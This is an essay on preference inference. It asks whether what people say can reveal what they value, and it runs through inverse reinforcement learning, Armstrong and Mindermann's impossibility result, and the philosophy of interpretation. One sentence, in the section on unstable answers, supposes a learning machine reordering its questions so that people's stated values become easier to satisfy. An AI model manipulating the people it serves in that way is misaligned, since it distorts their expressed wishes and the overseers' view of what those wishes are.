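# Verbal reports as behavior: can what people say settle what they value?

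## Why behavior alone cannot fix what a person values

Preference inference means working out what someone values from evidence about them, mostly what they choose and what they say. Economists do it when they infer what a shopper wants from her purchases, a method they call revealed preference. Computer scientists do it with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates the goal behind a person's actions, often so that a machine can then serve that goal. Everyone else does it informally in daily life. The inference has a gap, which a choice between two drinks can illustrate.

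A woman in a café takes tea instead of coffee. She may prefer tea and be good at getting what she likes, or she may prefer coffee and be bad at getting it, because she confuses the two pots or reaches for the wrong one out of habit. Her choice fits both explanations. Watching her for longer would help if her mistakes were occasional, but not if they were systematic, because a coffee lover who reliably picks the drink she likes less will take tea every day.

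Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized this worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person using three mathematical objects. The reward function, R, represents what she values by giving a numerical score to each action in each situation. The planner, p, is the process that turns those scores into behavior, and it includes all her good sense as well as her biases, forgetfulness and bad habits. The policy, π, specifies what she would do in every situation, including those she never meets. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair when they together produce exactly her policy, or p(R) = π.

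In their setup, the observer already knows the person's whole policy and can predict her every move. More watching would teach the observer nothing, so any remaining doubt about what she values does not come from a lack of data.

Behavior leaves much doubt about a person's reward function, because for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner maps R to π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π. So the tea drinker's behavior is compatible with loving coffee or hating all hot drinks. Behavior also does little to narrow down the planner, since it rules out only planners that could not produce her policy from any reward function.

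Even sensible-sounding accounts of a person differ on what the person values, not just absurd ones like a planner that ignores its input. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. The switch could be described as brain surgery forced on a machine that loves the first button, as the release of a machine that loves the second button from a tiresome obligation, or as a device that changes which button the machine enjoys. The machine's complete program is consistent with all three descriptions.

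A wrong guess about what a person values can do harm when someone acts on it to help them. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between what a course of action achieves and the best that was achievable. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which the regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. If the person's behavior rules out no reward function, the helper cannot rule that one out.

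### Five accounts of one tea drinker

Suppose the woman has a slightly richer policy. She drinks tea in the morning and after lunch, but at ten in the evening she drinks coffee and then lies awake. Most onlookers would conclude that she likes tea, wants to sleep, and underestimates the effect of caffeine late in the day. That is one compatible pair, and the other four in this table are also compatible.

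| Pair | What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible pair (p, R) | Tea, and a night's sleep | Well by day; in the evening she underrates the caffeine |
| Indifferent planner with an empty reward (p_π, 0) | Nothing: every action scores 0 | By a fixed routine that would be the same whatever she valued |
| Greedy planner (p_g, R_π) | Doing exactly what she does: each such act scores 1, every other act 0 | She takes the highest-scoring act of the moment |
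| Anti-greedy planner (−p_g, −R_π) | Not doing what she does: each such act scores −1, every other act 0 | She takes the lowest-scoring act of the moment |
| Negated sensible pair (−p, −R) | Going without tea, and lying awake | Backwards, except that her evening slip gets her the sleepless night she wants |

The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs are the degenerate ones. Each fits the policy trivially, because one half of the pair copies the whole policy and the other half contains almost nothing. They are also useless for explaining error. Under the indifferent or greedy planner, nothing she does is a mistake, including drinking coffee in the evening, and under the anti-greedy planner, everything she does is a mistake.

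The negated pair is more troubling because it is no less detailed than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by the rule −p(R) = p(−R), which means that it does with any set of values what the original planner would do with the opposite values. If the negative planner is given the opposite of her values, the two reversals cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Every sensible account of a person therefore has a negated counterpart that predicts all the same actions but assigns the person the opposite values.

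### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. This rule does not exclude the possibility that a woman hates tea and consistently acts against that preference. A referee for NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that published the paper, thought that showing this was the paper's new and important contribution, and that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret result in essence.

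The demonstration measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. It starts with the shortest program that outputs any pair of planner and reward function compatible with the tea drinker's policy. One added instruction applies the planner to the reward function, which produces her policy. A second turns the policy into an indifferent planner, and a third adds a reward function that is zero everywhere. These few extra lines are enough to output a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, the extra lines define a reward of 1 for whatever act the policy contains and 0 for the rest, and a planner that picks the act with the largest reward. The anti-greedy pair also needs two minus signs.

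The number of added lines does not depend on the person. If the shortest compatible description of someone were a million lines long (an invented figure), the degenerate ones would be only a few lines longer. All three are therefore at most a constant number of lines longer than the shortest possible description. Negating any pair adds only two minus signs, so a sensible pair and its negation are always about equally complex.

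These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by counting a language as reasonable only if it can express the few operations above in short programs. They also sketch a proof that the problem remains when the measure of complexity includes running time. Others suggested to them requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex. That would eliminate the three standard degenerate pairs, but not a pair whose planner is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half.

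The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are as simple, or nearly as simple, as the simplest possible pair. It doesn't show how simple the sensible pair is. The sensible pair might itself be the shortest description of the policy, in which case a strict search for the shortest program would find it before any of the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair's complexity is well above the minimum.

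Their reasons are informal. An account of someone's biases has to contain numbers. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to give the size of this effect on that person for each kind of good. People also disagree about what is a bias and what is a taste. American and Indian subjects explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and people who faced a well-known puzzle about gambles disagreed about the rational answer, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. A particular judgment about what counts as an error therefore seems to contain information that the policy lacks. Finally, thinkers have looked for a simple way to infer values from behavior for a very long time, without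 finding one.

These arguments are not conclusive. An account of human biases is long, but it may not be longer than the shortest description of human behavior, which must itself be enormous, and physicists' failure to finish physics is not evidence that the true laws are complicated. The referee made a related complaint about the submitted version, which used an unjustified assumption to turn the claim into a formal theorem, though the authors' reply persuaded the referee to raise the paper's score. The argument from the negated twin, however, does not depend on a conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, its opposite would be only a few symbols longer. Switching from one reasonable programming language to another can reverse a difference that small, and whether she likes tea should not depend on that choice.

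### Two milder ambiguities

Researchers had long known and accepted that behavior does not fully settle what a person values. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the older difficulties into representational and experimental ones.

The representational kind concerns units. Multiplying all of someone's scores by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best course of action unchanged in every environment. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as a price is the same in dollars and in cents, so it doesn't matter which version is the true one. Negation also multiplies every score by a constant, but that constant is −1, which reverses the ranking.

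Experimental ambiguity is more serious, but observing the agent in other environments can resolve it. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x, sometimes passing through a square y. This maze alone cannot show whether the agent values only x or also values y a little. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, an agent that now heads for y shows how the two compare. An experimenter who can design any environment can determine every score, up to a harmless choice of units, by repeatedly offering a sure outcome against a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of possible outcomes and ε is the tolerated error. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) similarly finds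 that, for a different model of choice, two suitably different environments are typically enough.

These solutions work because the experimenter knows how the agent turns values into choices. In Amin and Singh's mazes, the agent always behaves optimally. Without that knowledge, new environments don't help, because compatible pairs by definition imply the same choice in every situation. The lover of tea and her negated twin would still act alike if coffee were cheaper or the tea were across the road.

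### Normative assumptions

Telling the twins apart requires an assumption that no observation of behavior could establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. It concerns the reward function or the planner, and it favors one compatible pair over another. They connect it with Hume's point that statements about what ought to be don't follow from statements about what is. The most familiar example is full rationality. If we assume that the woman always gets what she wants most, then she wanted her evening coffee even with the sleepless night that followed. A weaker assumption might be that certain patterns of behavior are mistakes, or that some pairs are more probable than others before any evidence comes in.

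Economists have met the same problem. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, argue that every conclusion in economics about what makes people better off depends on assumptions that choices cannot reveal. They also show how much we can infer with a modest assumption. Suppose a woman bets on tails after three heads in a row and on heads after three tails, even when this means accepting smaller prizes. If we assume that money is worth the same to her however a coin lands, we can infer that she mistakenly believes the other side is "due". Now suppose that after three heads she prefers a gamble paying four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one paying five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she is giving up five apples for four oranges, so we can also infer that she likes oranges better. Without the assumption about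 money, though, her bets could instead mean that she simply enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads and is making no error.

Work on inverse reinforcement learning still depends on such assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds beliefs and patience to the unknowns, and a policy cannot determine all of them without further restrictions. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study someone who is still finding out what she likes, and how much an observer can learn about her preferences depends on the assumptions made. If the observer assumes only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero, her behavior will show which option is best, but no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much better it is. If she chooses randomly, with the probability of each option rising exponentially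 with how much she thinks she likes it, and her estimates of her own tastes converge on the truth, then the observer can work out how much she likes each option from how often she chooses it.

Real people fit neither description exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that fully explaining how human preferences lead to behavior would mean answering many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology, and they expect every usable model to be partly wrong.

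Yet people constantly judge one another's wants and lapses, and they often agree. Almost nobody thinks that shoppers whose offers vary with the digits of their social security numbers are expressing a deep value. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Their paper does not spell out those assumptions.

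Most people would ask the tea drinker which drink she likes rather than try to infer it from watching her. She presumably knows better than an observer does, and she can answer in a word. But her answer is also behavior, so it is unclear whether it can serve as a normative assumption.

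## Counting what people say as part of their behavior

Asking the tea drinker which drink she prefers puts her in a new situation, and her reply is an action she takes in it. The theory of planners and reward functions can represent both the situation and the action. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), another version of the Occam's razor paper, uses a finite set of situations, a finite set of actions, and scores that all lie between −1 and 1.

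To include speech, we add every sentence the woman might say to the set of actions, and every question anyone might ask her to the set of situations. Her policy π then specifies what she drinks at breakfast, what she replies when a waiter asks what she likes, and what she would tell her doctor after a sleepless night. Her reward function scores sentences as well as drinks. English has infinitely many sentences, but limiting each answer to ten thousand words keeps the set of actions finite without excluding anything she would really say. A situation can also include earlier events. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, the policy responds to a person's whole history, so the same question can count as two different situations depending on what came before it.

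The theorem that behavior rules out no reward function holds for every policy, including her enlarged one. The proof changes only in that the planner now produces her sentences as well as her choices. The simplicity results also carry over. The shortest program for her policy becomes longer because it has to reproduce every conversation she could have, but turning it into a degenerate pair takes the same few extra lines as before, and negating a sensible pair still takes two minus signs.

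In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a spelling bee contestant gets a letter wrong, curses, says "I'm such an idiot", blushes and looks at the floor. Taken purely as behavior, none of this shows whether the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. To conclude that they did, we have to assume that expressions of shame carry information about values, rather than just being more behavior.

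### Five readings of "I prefer tea"

Suppose the woman takes tea at breakfast, says "I prefer tea" when asked which drink she prefers, and then says "Yes" when asked whether she was sincere. All five pairs from the earlier table extend to these three acts.

| Pair | Taking tea | Saying "I prefer tea" | Saying "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible pair (p, R) | She likes tea and gets it | She wants to answer honestly, and does | True: she said what she believed |
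| Indifferent planner with an empty reward (p_π, 0) | Routine | Routine; the sentence is false, because she prefers nothing | Routine |
| Greedy planner (p_g, R_π) | Taking tea scores 1 in itself | Uttering these words scores 1 in itself, true or not | Uttering this word scores 1 in itself |
| Anti-greedy planner (−p_g, −R_π) | Taking tea scores −1, and she takes the lowest score | Uttering these words scores −1, so she utters them | Uttering this word scores −1, so she utters it |
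| Negated sensible pair (−p, −R) | She dislikes tea and gets it by acting backwards | She would rather say "I prefer coffee", and says the reverse | She would rather say "No", and says the reverse |

Under the greedy pair, the woman values saying the sentence for its own sake, as someone might enjoy humming a tune. Her statement is true at breakfast, since taking tea scores higher than taking coffee, but its truth plays no part in why she says it. If she said "I prefer tea" at ten in the evening with a coffee in her hand, the sentence would be false by the pair's own scores, and saying it would still score 1.

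The negated twin says "I prefer tea" although she prefers coffee, but she has no motive to deceive. The original reward function ranks saying "I prefer tea" above saying "I prefer coffee", and its negative reverses that ranking. The twin would therefore rather say that she prefers coffee, which is true. She says the opposite of what she wants to say, so she is easy to mistake for a liar.

Expressions of regret don't settle what someone values either. At three in the morning the woman says "I should never have had that coffee", which most people would accept as good evidence that the coffee was a mistake. Under the greedy pair, she valued drinking coffee at ten and values saying this at three, so she has made no mistake. Under the negated pair, she is pleased to be awake and wants to say so, but says the opposite.

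A small model in *Normative assumptions: regret*, a follow-up to Armstrong's post about the two-button machine, shows why words have so little grip here. A man receives either a sword or an iPhone, each with a 50% chance, and then says either that he is happy with his gift or that he is unhappy with it. Four numbers describe what he values:

- α is how much more he values getting the sword than getting the phone.
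- β is how much more he values saying "happy" than saying "unhappy", whatever he got.
- γ is an addition to β that applies only after he gets the sword.
- δ is an addition to β that applies only after he gets the phone.

Suppose he says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the phone. If he is fully rational, β + γ must be at least zero and β + δ must be at most zero. If he is fully anti-rational, always doing what he values least, both inequalities reverse. None of these conditions includes α, so what he says limits how much he can value saying things but not how much he can value swords.

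This looks like a trick to most people because they take "I'm happy with my gift" to be about the gift, a link that the model leaves out. Nothing in his behavior establishes that link, so an observer has to supply it by working out what the words mean and then assuming that people's words track their values.

### Questions about answers

An investigator who doubts an answer usually asks another question. Asking "Were you sincere?" did not distinguish between the five readings of the tea drinker. The investigator could then ask "Was that 'yes' sincere?", then question the answer to that, and so on without end.

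This interrogation fails even with unlimited time, because every compatible pair produces the same answers. The policy already contains her answer to each question in the series, so the observer knows them all before asking.

*Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, another post in the same series, describes how the regress arises when we ask people about their values. People sometimes lie, mislead or leave things out, and if we asked them which of their statements to trust, we would be relying on their statements again. The post's example is someone who says "I am not racist" and then "I am telling the truth in the previous statement". Someone willing to say the first falsely would presumably be willing to say the second too. Asking other people to judge the speaker's honesty, for instance by labelling a collection of lies, adds their behavior to the evidence and raises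 the same doubts about them.

Cross-examination does expose false statements in ordinary life, and the argument allows for that. If the tea drinker says today that she has always preferred tea and tomorrow that she never has, at least one statement is false, provided her words have kept their meaning. The observer can therefore reject the hypothesis that everything she says is true. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence for that hypothesis than contradictory answers are against it. A careful liar is also consistent, and so is the negated twin of a perfectly consistent woman, because the two give the same answers.

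The regress stops only if the observer decides to trust the answers at some level. *Normative assumptions: regret* suggests asking people whether the regret they expressed in a given situation was likely to be genuine, and assuming that their answers are correct. That could be a good choice, since someone who tells her aunt that she loves a vase may say frankly, a week later and in other company, whether she meant it. But trusting the later remark over the earlier one is a normative assumption, and she can't supply it by saying that the later remark was the honest one.

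Even a questioner who somehow knew that the "yes" was true could not be sure which drink the woman likes. Being sincere only means saying what she believes, and she might be wrong about what she likes.

### Do speech and choice need a common source?

One could object that choosing tea and reporting a preference for tea are different kinds of act. People choose drinks to get something. When the woman reports her preference, she may just look inward, find it and describe it, like a gauge giving a reading, with no goal beyond answering. If so, it seems wrong to treat her sentence as an action that a planner selects for its score, and the argument might seem to depend on that mistake.

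The argument needs only the premise that speech is some output of the person. This is much weaker than the premise that the same pursuit of goals produces both what people choose and what they say.

To see why, suppose one faculty, c, turns the woman's values into choices, and a separate one, r, turns them into words. The planner is then the pair p(R) = (c(R), r(R)). Now take any reward function, such as one that gives tea the worst possible score. Let c produce her actual choices and r her actual sentences, whatever her values are. Together they yield her complete policy. Separating reporting from choosing therefore gives the observer a second unknown map to work out, from values to words, but no new way to find the values.

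We trust a thermometer because we know how it works or have checked it against something whose temperature we know. The woman's faculty for reporting her values might produce accurate reports, reversed ones, or only polite answers. To check it, we would need another way to learn her values, and her choices don't provide one until we know how her faculty for choosing works.

Speech does narrow the possibilities a little. Suppose, for simplicity, that each faculty is either straight or reversed. If the woman takes tea and says that she prefers tea, either she prefers tea and both faculties are straight, or she prefers coffee and both are reversed. The observer can rule out every reading on which only one is reversed. If she had taken tea and said "I prefer coffee", exactly one would be reversed, and the observer could not tell which. In both cases the observer learns from her answer whether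 the two faculties match, but not which drink she prefers.

Granting the strong premise would not solve the observer's problem either. It would rule out accounts on which the woman chooses well and reports badly, but any single planner that governs both her choices and her words has a negative, so the observer still could not rule out her twin. The gift model in *Normative assumptions: regret* also considers people who are rational about getting the sword and anti-rational about expressing preferences, or the other way round. These split planners are more complicated than uniform ones, so a preference for simplicity can count against them, but in the model it does so only after the observer has assumed that people express regret correctly.

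The idea that speaking is a kind of behavior is much older than this literature. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner developed it in *Verbal Behavior* (1957), which explains utterances by the circumstances that prompt them and the way other people respond. He called an utterance a "mand" when it comes from some lack or discomfort in the speaker and typically brings a particular result, as when a thirsty person says "Tea, please" and gets tea. He called it a "tact" when an object or event prompts it, as when someone sees a teapot and says "tea". The sentence "I prefer tea" could be either. A customer who says it to a waiter is making a request because she wants a drink. If she says it to a pollster, she gets nothing for it, so if anything prompts the sentence, it must be something inside her. Skinner doubted that people could describe such private events precisely, because the adults who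 teach a child the words can observe only the outward signs.

Skinner's distinction suggests that whether speech and choice have a common source depends on who is asking. The theorem holds either way, and it doesn't depend on Skinner's suspicion of explanations that appeal to inner states. The tea drinker's preference may be real, and stored somewhere in her brain, even if her behavior is not enough to reveal it.

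### Taking her at her word

Counting answers as behavior also creates a difficulty for Armstrong and Mindermann. They conjecture that the sensible account of a person is much more complex than the simplest one, partly because it contains judgments about errors that the policy seems to lack. Once the policy includes everything the woman would say, it includes her judgments about her own errors. A short rule that takes her stated values literally can then extract a reward function from the policy.

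For each situation s and action a, the rule sets the score R_lit(s, a) to the number she would give if asked, "On a scale from −1 to 1, how much do you value doing a in s?" Nobody has to ask her, since her policy already contains her answers. Combining R_lit with the indifferent planner p_π gives a compatible pair, (p_π, R_lit), whose program is only some fixed number of lines longer than the program for her policy. The planner doesn't explain why she errs, but someone who wants to bring her the right drink needs only the reward function, and R_lit looks sensible.

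The rule also bears on a formal step in the 2018 version of the paper. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how far a person falls short in each situation with the function

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max_a R(s, a),

which is the score of what she does minus the best score she could have had. For the indifferent and greedy pairs, B is zero everywhere, and for the anti-greedy pair it is −1 everywhere. For a sensible pair it should vary from one situation to the next in a complicated way. To prove that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, they assume that B remains complex even for someone who already has the policy. They add that a simple route from the policy to B would undermine this assumption.

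Taking her literally looks like such a route. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that she rates tea at 0.8 and coffee at 0.1 for breakfast, and tea at 0.6 and coffee at 0.2 for ten in the evening. She has tea at breakfast, so B is 0, and coffee in the evening, so B is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. A few lines of code are enough to locate and measure her mistake. If her stated values are roughly right, the information about her errors was already in the policy, which counts against the conjecture.

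Simplicity still can't pick out her values, however. The literal pair is a few lines longer than her policy, and so is each degenerate pair. On a strict count the literal pair is probably longer, because an empty reward function takes a single instruction, while R_lit needs the text of the question, a way of putting any situation into words, and a way of turning her reply into a number. A programming language with those operations built in could reverse the result. Either way, the difference is a fixed number of lines that depends on the language and not on her, so the pairs are at best tied on simplicity.

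Other pairs are also compatible with her policy and differ very little in length from the literal pair. Adding a minus sign gives (p_π, −R_lit), on which she values the opposite of whatever she says she values. Other short rules would use only what she tells waiters, or only what she says before noon. To prefer the literal rule, an observer needs a reason to think that people's statements are mostly true, and program length doesn't provide one.

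In an online exchange with Armstrong, a reader made a related suggestion. A person, unlike the two-button machine, can consider a statement about her own reward function and approve or reject it, so her approval might help to find the right one. Armstrong had already explained in the exchange why he expected simple constraints to fall short. Ruling out any particular reward function is easy and takes at most one bit of information. But very many would remain, many of them simpler than the sensible one, and ruling them all out would amount to writing the sensible one by hand. The literal rule avoids that work by assuming that all the person's answers are right.

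Armstrong and Mindermann also reply to the appeal to self-assessment by arguing that people's assessments of their own values and rationality shift with their personal history and with the order of the questions. They cite, among other works, a survey study by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig (1983), which found that Americans were more willing to let Japan restrict imports from America if an interviewer had first asked whether America should be allowed to restrict imports from Japan. People who had claimed the right for their own country apparently felt that they should be even-handed. If the tea drinker's answers shift in this way, the policy contains several answers to each question, and "take her stated values literally" does not yet define a reward function.

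This reply only partly defends the conjecture. Someone could repair the rule in a line or two, by always asking the questions in alphabetical order or by averaging her answers over all possible orders. But the instability does show that the repaired rule would be arbitrary, since it is hard to believe that what she values depends on the alphabet.

A rule that people would actually endorse would have to be more discriminating. *Normative assumptions: regret* describes a speaker who might be talking in private, to a beloved but formal relative who has just handed over the present, or about some other gift. Whether to believe her depends on the context in a complicated way, so a rule that captured all of this would no longer be short. There is therefore a short rule that gives her stated values, and there may be a long one that gives her actual values. The conjecture is safe only if no short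 rule comes close enough to them to count as sensible, and nobody has shown that.

Unstable answers also cause a practical problem. *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, part of an online discussion of machines that learn people's goals, contrasts taking what people say at face value with modelling how their preferences lead them to say it. In such a model, treating people as perfectly reliable means assuming that nobody can influence what they say about a fixed preference. The survey result contradicts that assumption. A machine that still took answers at face value could make the tea drinker's "values" easier to satisfy just by changing the order of its questions.

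### Prediction and modest assumptions

Asking people what they prefer is still useful. A waiter who hears "I prefer tea" can predict with some confidence that the woman will order tea. The prediction works equally well for her negated twin, who speaks and orders in the same way. It relies on a regularity between what people say and what they do, which can be observed without knowing what anyone values. Asking also helps because real observers never have the whole policy. They have seen only a few breakfasts, and a single question may save them weeks of watching.

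The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a method for studying the mind around this use of reports. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he proposed that experimenters record what their subjects say, interpret the recordings as statements, and compile from them a description of how things seem to each subject. Further research would then investigate whether anything in the subject's brain matches the description. Dennett compared the experimenter to a reader of a novel, who can describe the story's events without believing they happened. On this approach, "I prefer tea" is data that any theory of the woman must explain, and one possible explanation is that she does prefer tea.

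Dennett's method starts from more than behavior, though. To interpret sounds as statements, the experimenter has to adopt what Dennett called the intentional stance and treat the speaker as a mostly rational agent with beliefs and desires, which is a substantial assumption about the planner. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* separates two purposes for making this assumption. Dennett makes it because it helps predict what someone will do. A helper who wants to satisfy someone's preferences needs a stance that gets those preferences right, and good predictions don't guarantee that, since an account and its negation predict behavior equally well.

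Modest assumptions can make speech informative about values. In the gift model, if the observer assumes that the man's expressions of happiness and regret reflect how he values the gifts, then α must be at least zero, meaning that he likes the sword at least as much as the phone. His words could not establish this without the assumption. The assumption does not show that he is rational, because he may value the sword, want to lie about it, and bungle the lie.

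Some researchers already use speech in this way. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) responds to Armstrong and Mindermann's critique partly by collecting participants' written reasons for their choices and using software to classify the values behind those reasons. As behavior, a written reason is one more entry in the policy, and a participant's negated twin would write the same one. It becomes evidence about values if the researcher assumes that people's stated reasons reflect the values behind their choices.

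*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in the answers of AI systems, reviews psychological evidence that people often misidentify the causes of their own judgments and can even explain choices they never made. It also notes that a report can be accurate about something narrower. Someone who says "I chose this response because it was helpful" may be right that it seemed helpful when she chose it, without knowing which of its features made it seem so.

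## Working out beliefs, desires and word meanings together

So far, "I prefer tea" has been a string of sounds the woman makes in certain situations. To use it as a report, an observer also has to know what it means. Nobody can tell that from the sounds alone, so speech gives the observer new data but also something new to work out.

Suppose a stranger hears a woman say "I want tea" but doesn't know her language. For simplicity, assume that her word "tea" means either tea or coffee, that she wants one of the two drinks, and that she speaks either truthfully or untruthfully. Four of the eight possible combinations fit what she said.

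| What "tea" means | What she wants | How she speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | Tea | Truthfully |
| Tea | Coffee | Untruthfully |
| Coffee | Coffee | Truthfully |
| Coffee | Tea | Untruthfully |

If we change one entry in a row, she would no longer have said "I want tea", but if we then change another, she would. So the stranger can offset any assumption about the word by changing his assumption about her desire or her honesty. Her sentence rules out four of the eight combinations, but she wants tea in two of the remaining four, the same proportion as before. The stranger has learned how her desire depends on her honesty and the word's meaning, but nothing about which drink she wants.

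The short rule that takes her stated values literally has the same gap, because it assumes that her "1" means the top of the scale. If her "1" meant the bottom, the same answers would mean she held the opposite values.

### Quine's rabbit and Davidson's sentences

The American philosopher W. V. Quine made this freedom famous in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since the two are always present together. The linguist can keep either translation by adjusting how he translates other words, such as the one for "same". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of translation.

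Much of the indeterminacy in translation doesn't matter if we only want to know what people value. The same cup will satisfy a woman who wants a cup of tea and a woman who wants the undetached parts of one. It matters when a new translation changes which whole sentences are true, as when "tea" is translated as "coffee".

Donald Davidson, who had studied with Quine at Harvard, came to the problem through experiments on choice. Much of his early work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, was in decision theory, the mathematical study of how beliefs and desires combine in choice. At Stanford in the 1950s, he tested whether people choose as the theory predicts. An experimenter has to describe the options, so the subject is choosing between sentences, and the experimenter assumes that she understands them as he does. The results repeatedly cast doubt on that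 assumption, because the wording of an option could affect the choice. When a subject reversed her preference, her values might have been inconsistent, or she might have understood two descriptions differently. Davidson concluded that decision theory needed to include a theory of meaning.

He saw two problems with the same structure. A person's choice depends on what she wants and on what she thinks her options will lead to. Whether she holds a sentence true depends on what she believes and on what she takes the sentence to mean. In both cases, an observer who sees only the result has to work out both of the things it depends on.

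Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician and philosopher, had solved the first problem in the 1920s. In his method, an experimenter finds someone who prefers tea to coffee, and an event she doesn't otherwise care about. He offers her a choice between two gambles. One gives her tea if the event happens and coffee if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. If she has no preference between them, she must think the event is as likely to happen as not. The experimenter can then use further gambles on the same event to measure how much she likes other things, and use those measurements to work out how likely she thinks other events are. But he has to know her language to explain the gambles to her.

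Davidson's unified theory starts instead from a single attitude, preferring that one sentence be true rather than another. He hoped that an interpreter could detect this attitude without knowing what either sentence means. He combined it with Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which gives a probability and a desirability to anything that might be true.

The interpreter begins with the logical words. If it would be good news that a sentence is true, it can't also be good news that it is false. Davidson showed that this fact leaves a recognizable pattern in the preferences of anyone whose language has a connective meaning "not both", and logicians can define "not", "and" and "or" from that one connective. Next come the probabilities. If a sentence that is true whatever happens has a desirability of 0, then for any other sentence s that matters to her

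prob(s) = 1 / (1 − des(s)/des(not-s)).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "There is tea left" has a desirability of 3 for her and its negation has a desirability of −1. Since 3 is three times as far from zero as −1, the two balance only if she thinks the sentence is a third as likely to be true as its negation. She therefore gives it a probability of 1/4.

The interpreter works out meanings last. If the speaker's confidence in an unknown sentence rises whenever the coffee is ready and falls when it isn't, the interpreter can guess that the sentence means that the coffee is ready. The interpreter can work out more abstract sentences partly from what the speaker treats as evidence for them. Throughout, the interpreter has to assume that the speaker is largely consistent and mostly right about what is in plain view.

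The woman's negated twin has the same degrees of belief, because reversing the sign of every desirability leaves the ratio des(s)/des(not-s) in the formula unchanged. The test for "not both" also gives the same result, because the same rule applies to bad news as to good news. The twin's words therefore get the same meanings, and only her desires are reversed. Davidson avoids this ambiguity by starting with what a person *prefers* true. An interpreter who sees only which sentence a person picks must first assume that people pick the sentences they prefer. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise the related puzzle of how the interpreter can tell whether someone picks a sentence because she wants it to be true or because she thinks it is.

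### Lewis's problem and his six principles

David Lewis, another American philosopher, did not give his interpreter even one attitude to start from. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and nothing else about him in particular. There is one known item and there are three to solve for:

- P, the known item, is the whole truth about Karl as a physical system, including his history and how he would react to anything that might happen to him.
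- Ao is what Karl believes and desires, and how strongly, expressed in our language.
- Ak is what he believes and desires, expressed in his own language.
- M is what his sentences mean, above all the conditions under which each one is true.

Ao and Ak describe the same attitudes, but at first we can't match the two descriptions. We might work out that Karl wants a hot drink and that he would accept a certain sentence in his own language, without knowing that the sentence is about the drink.

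P covers every particle in Karl's brain as well as everything he would do, so it contains more than the policy π. Lewis asks how these physical facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, not how anyone could discover it. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, any remaining doubt does not come from a lack of data.

Lewis connects the items with six principles taken from what he calls our common-sense theory of persons. He allows that the principles overlap and that he may have missed some.

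| Principle | What it constrains | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Ao, in light of P | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, in our opinion, given the life he has led |
| Rationalization | Ao, in light of P | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | Ao and M | He takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully in his language |
| Generativity | M | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
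| Manifestation | Ak, in light of P | What he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes |
| Triangle | Ao, M and Ak | His attitudes are the same in his language as in ours |

Rationalization and charity are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Rationalization restricts the planner. Lewis states it in terms of decision theory, so that what Karl does at a given moment should have the highest expected utility, or tie for the highest, among his options, according to his own beliefs and desires. Charity restricts those beliefs and desires. Lewis prefers to assume that Karl and we share roughly the same basic values and the same way of learning from evidence, so that most differences between us come from what has happened to us. A cruder version would give Karl our own beliefs and desires. Lewis adds that upbringing can also change values. For example, Karl may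 or may not have learned to like raw eel.

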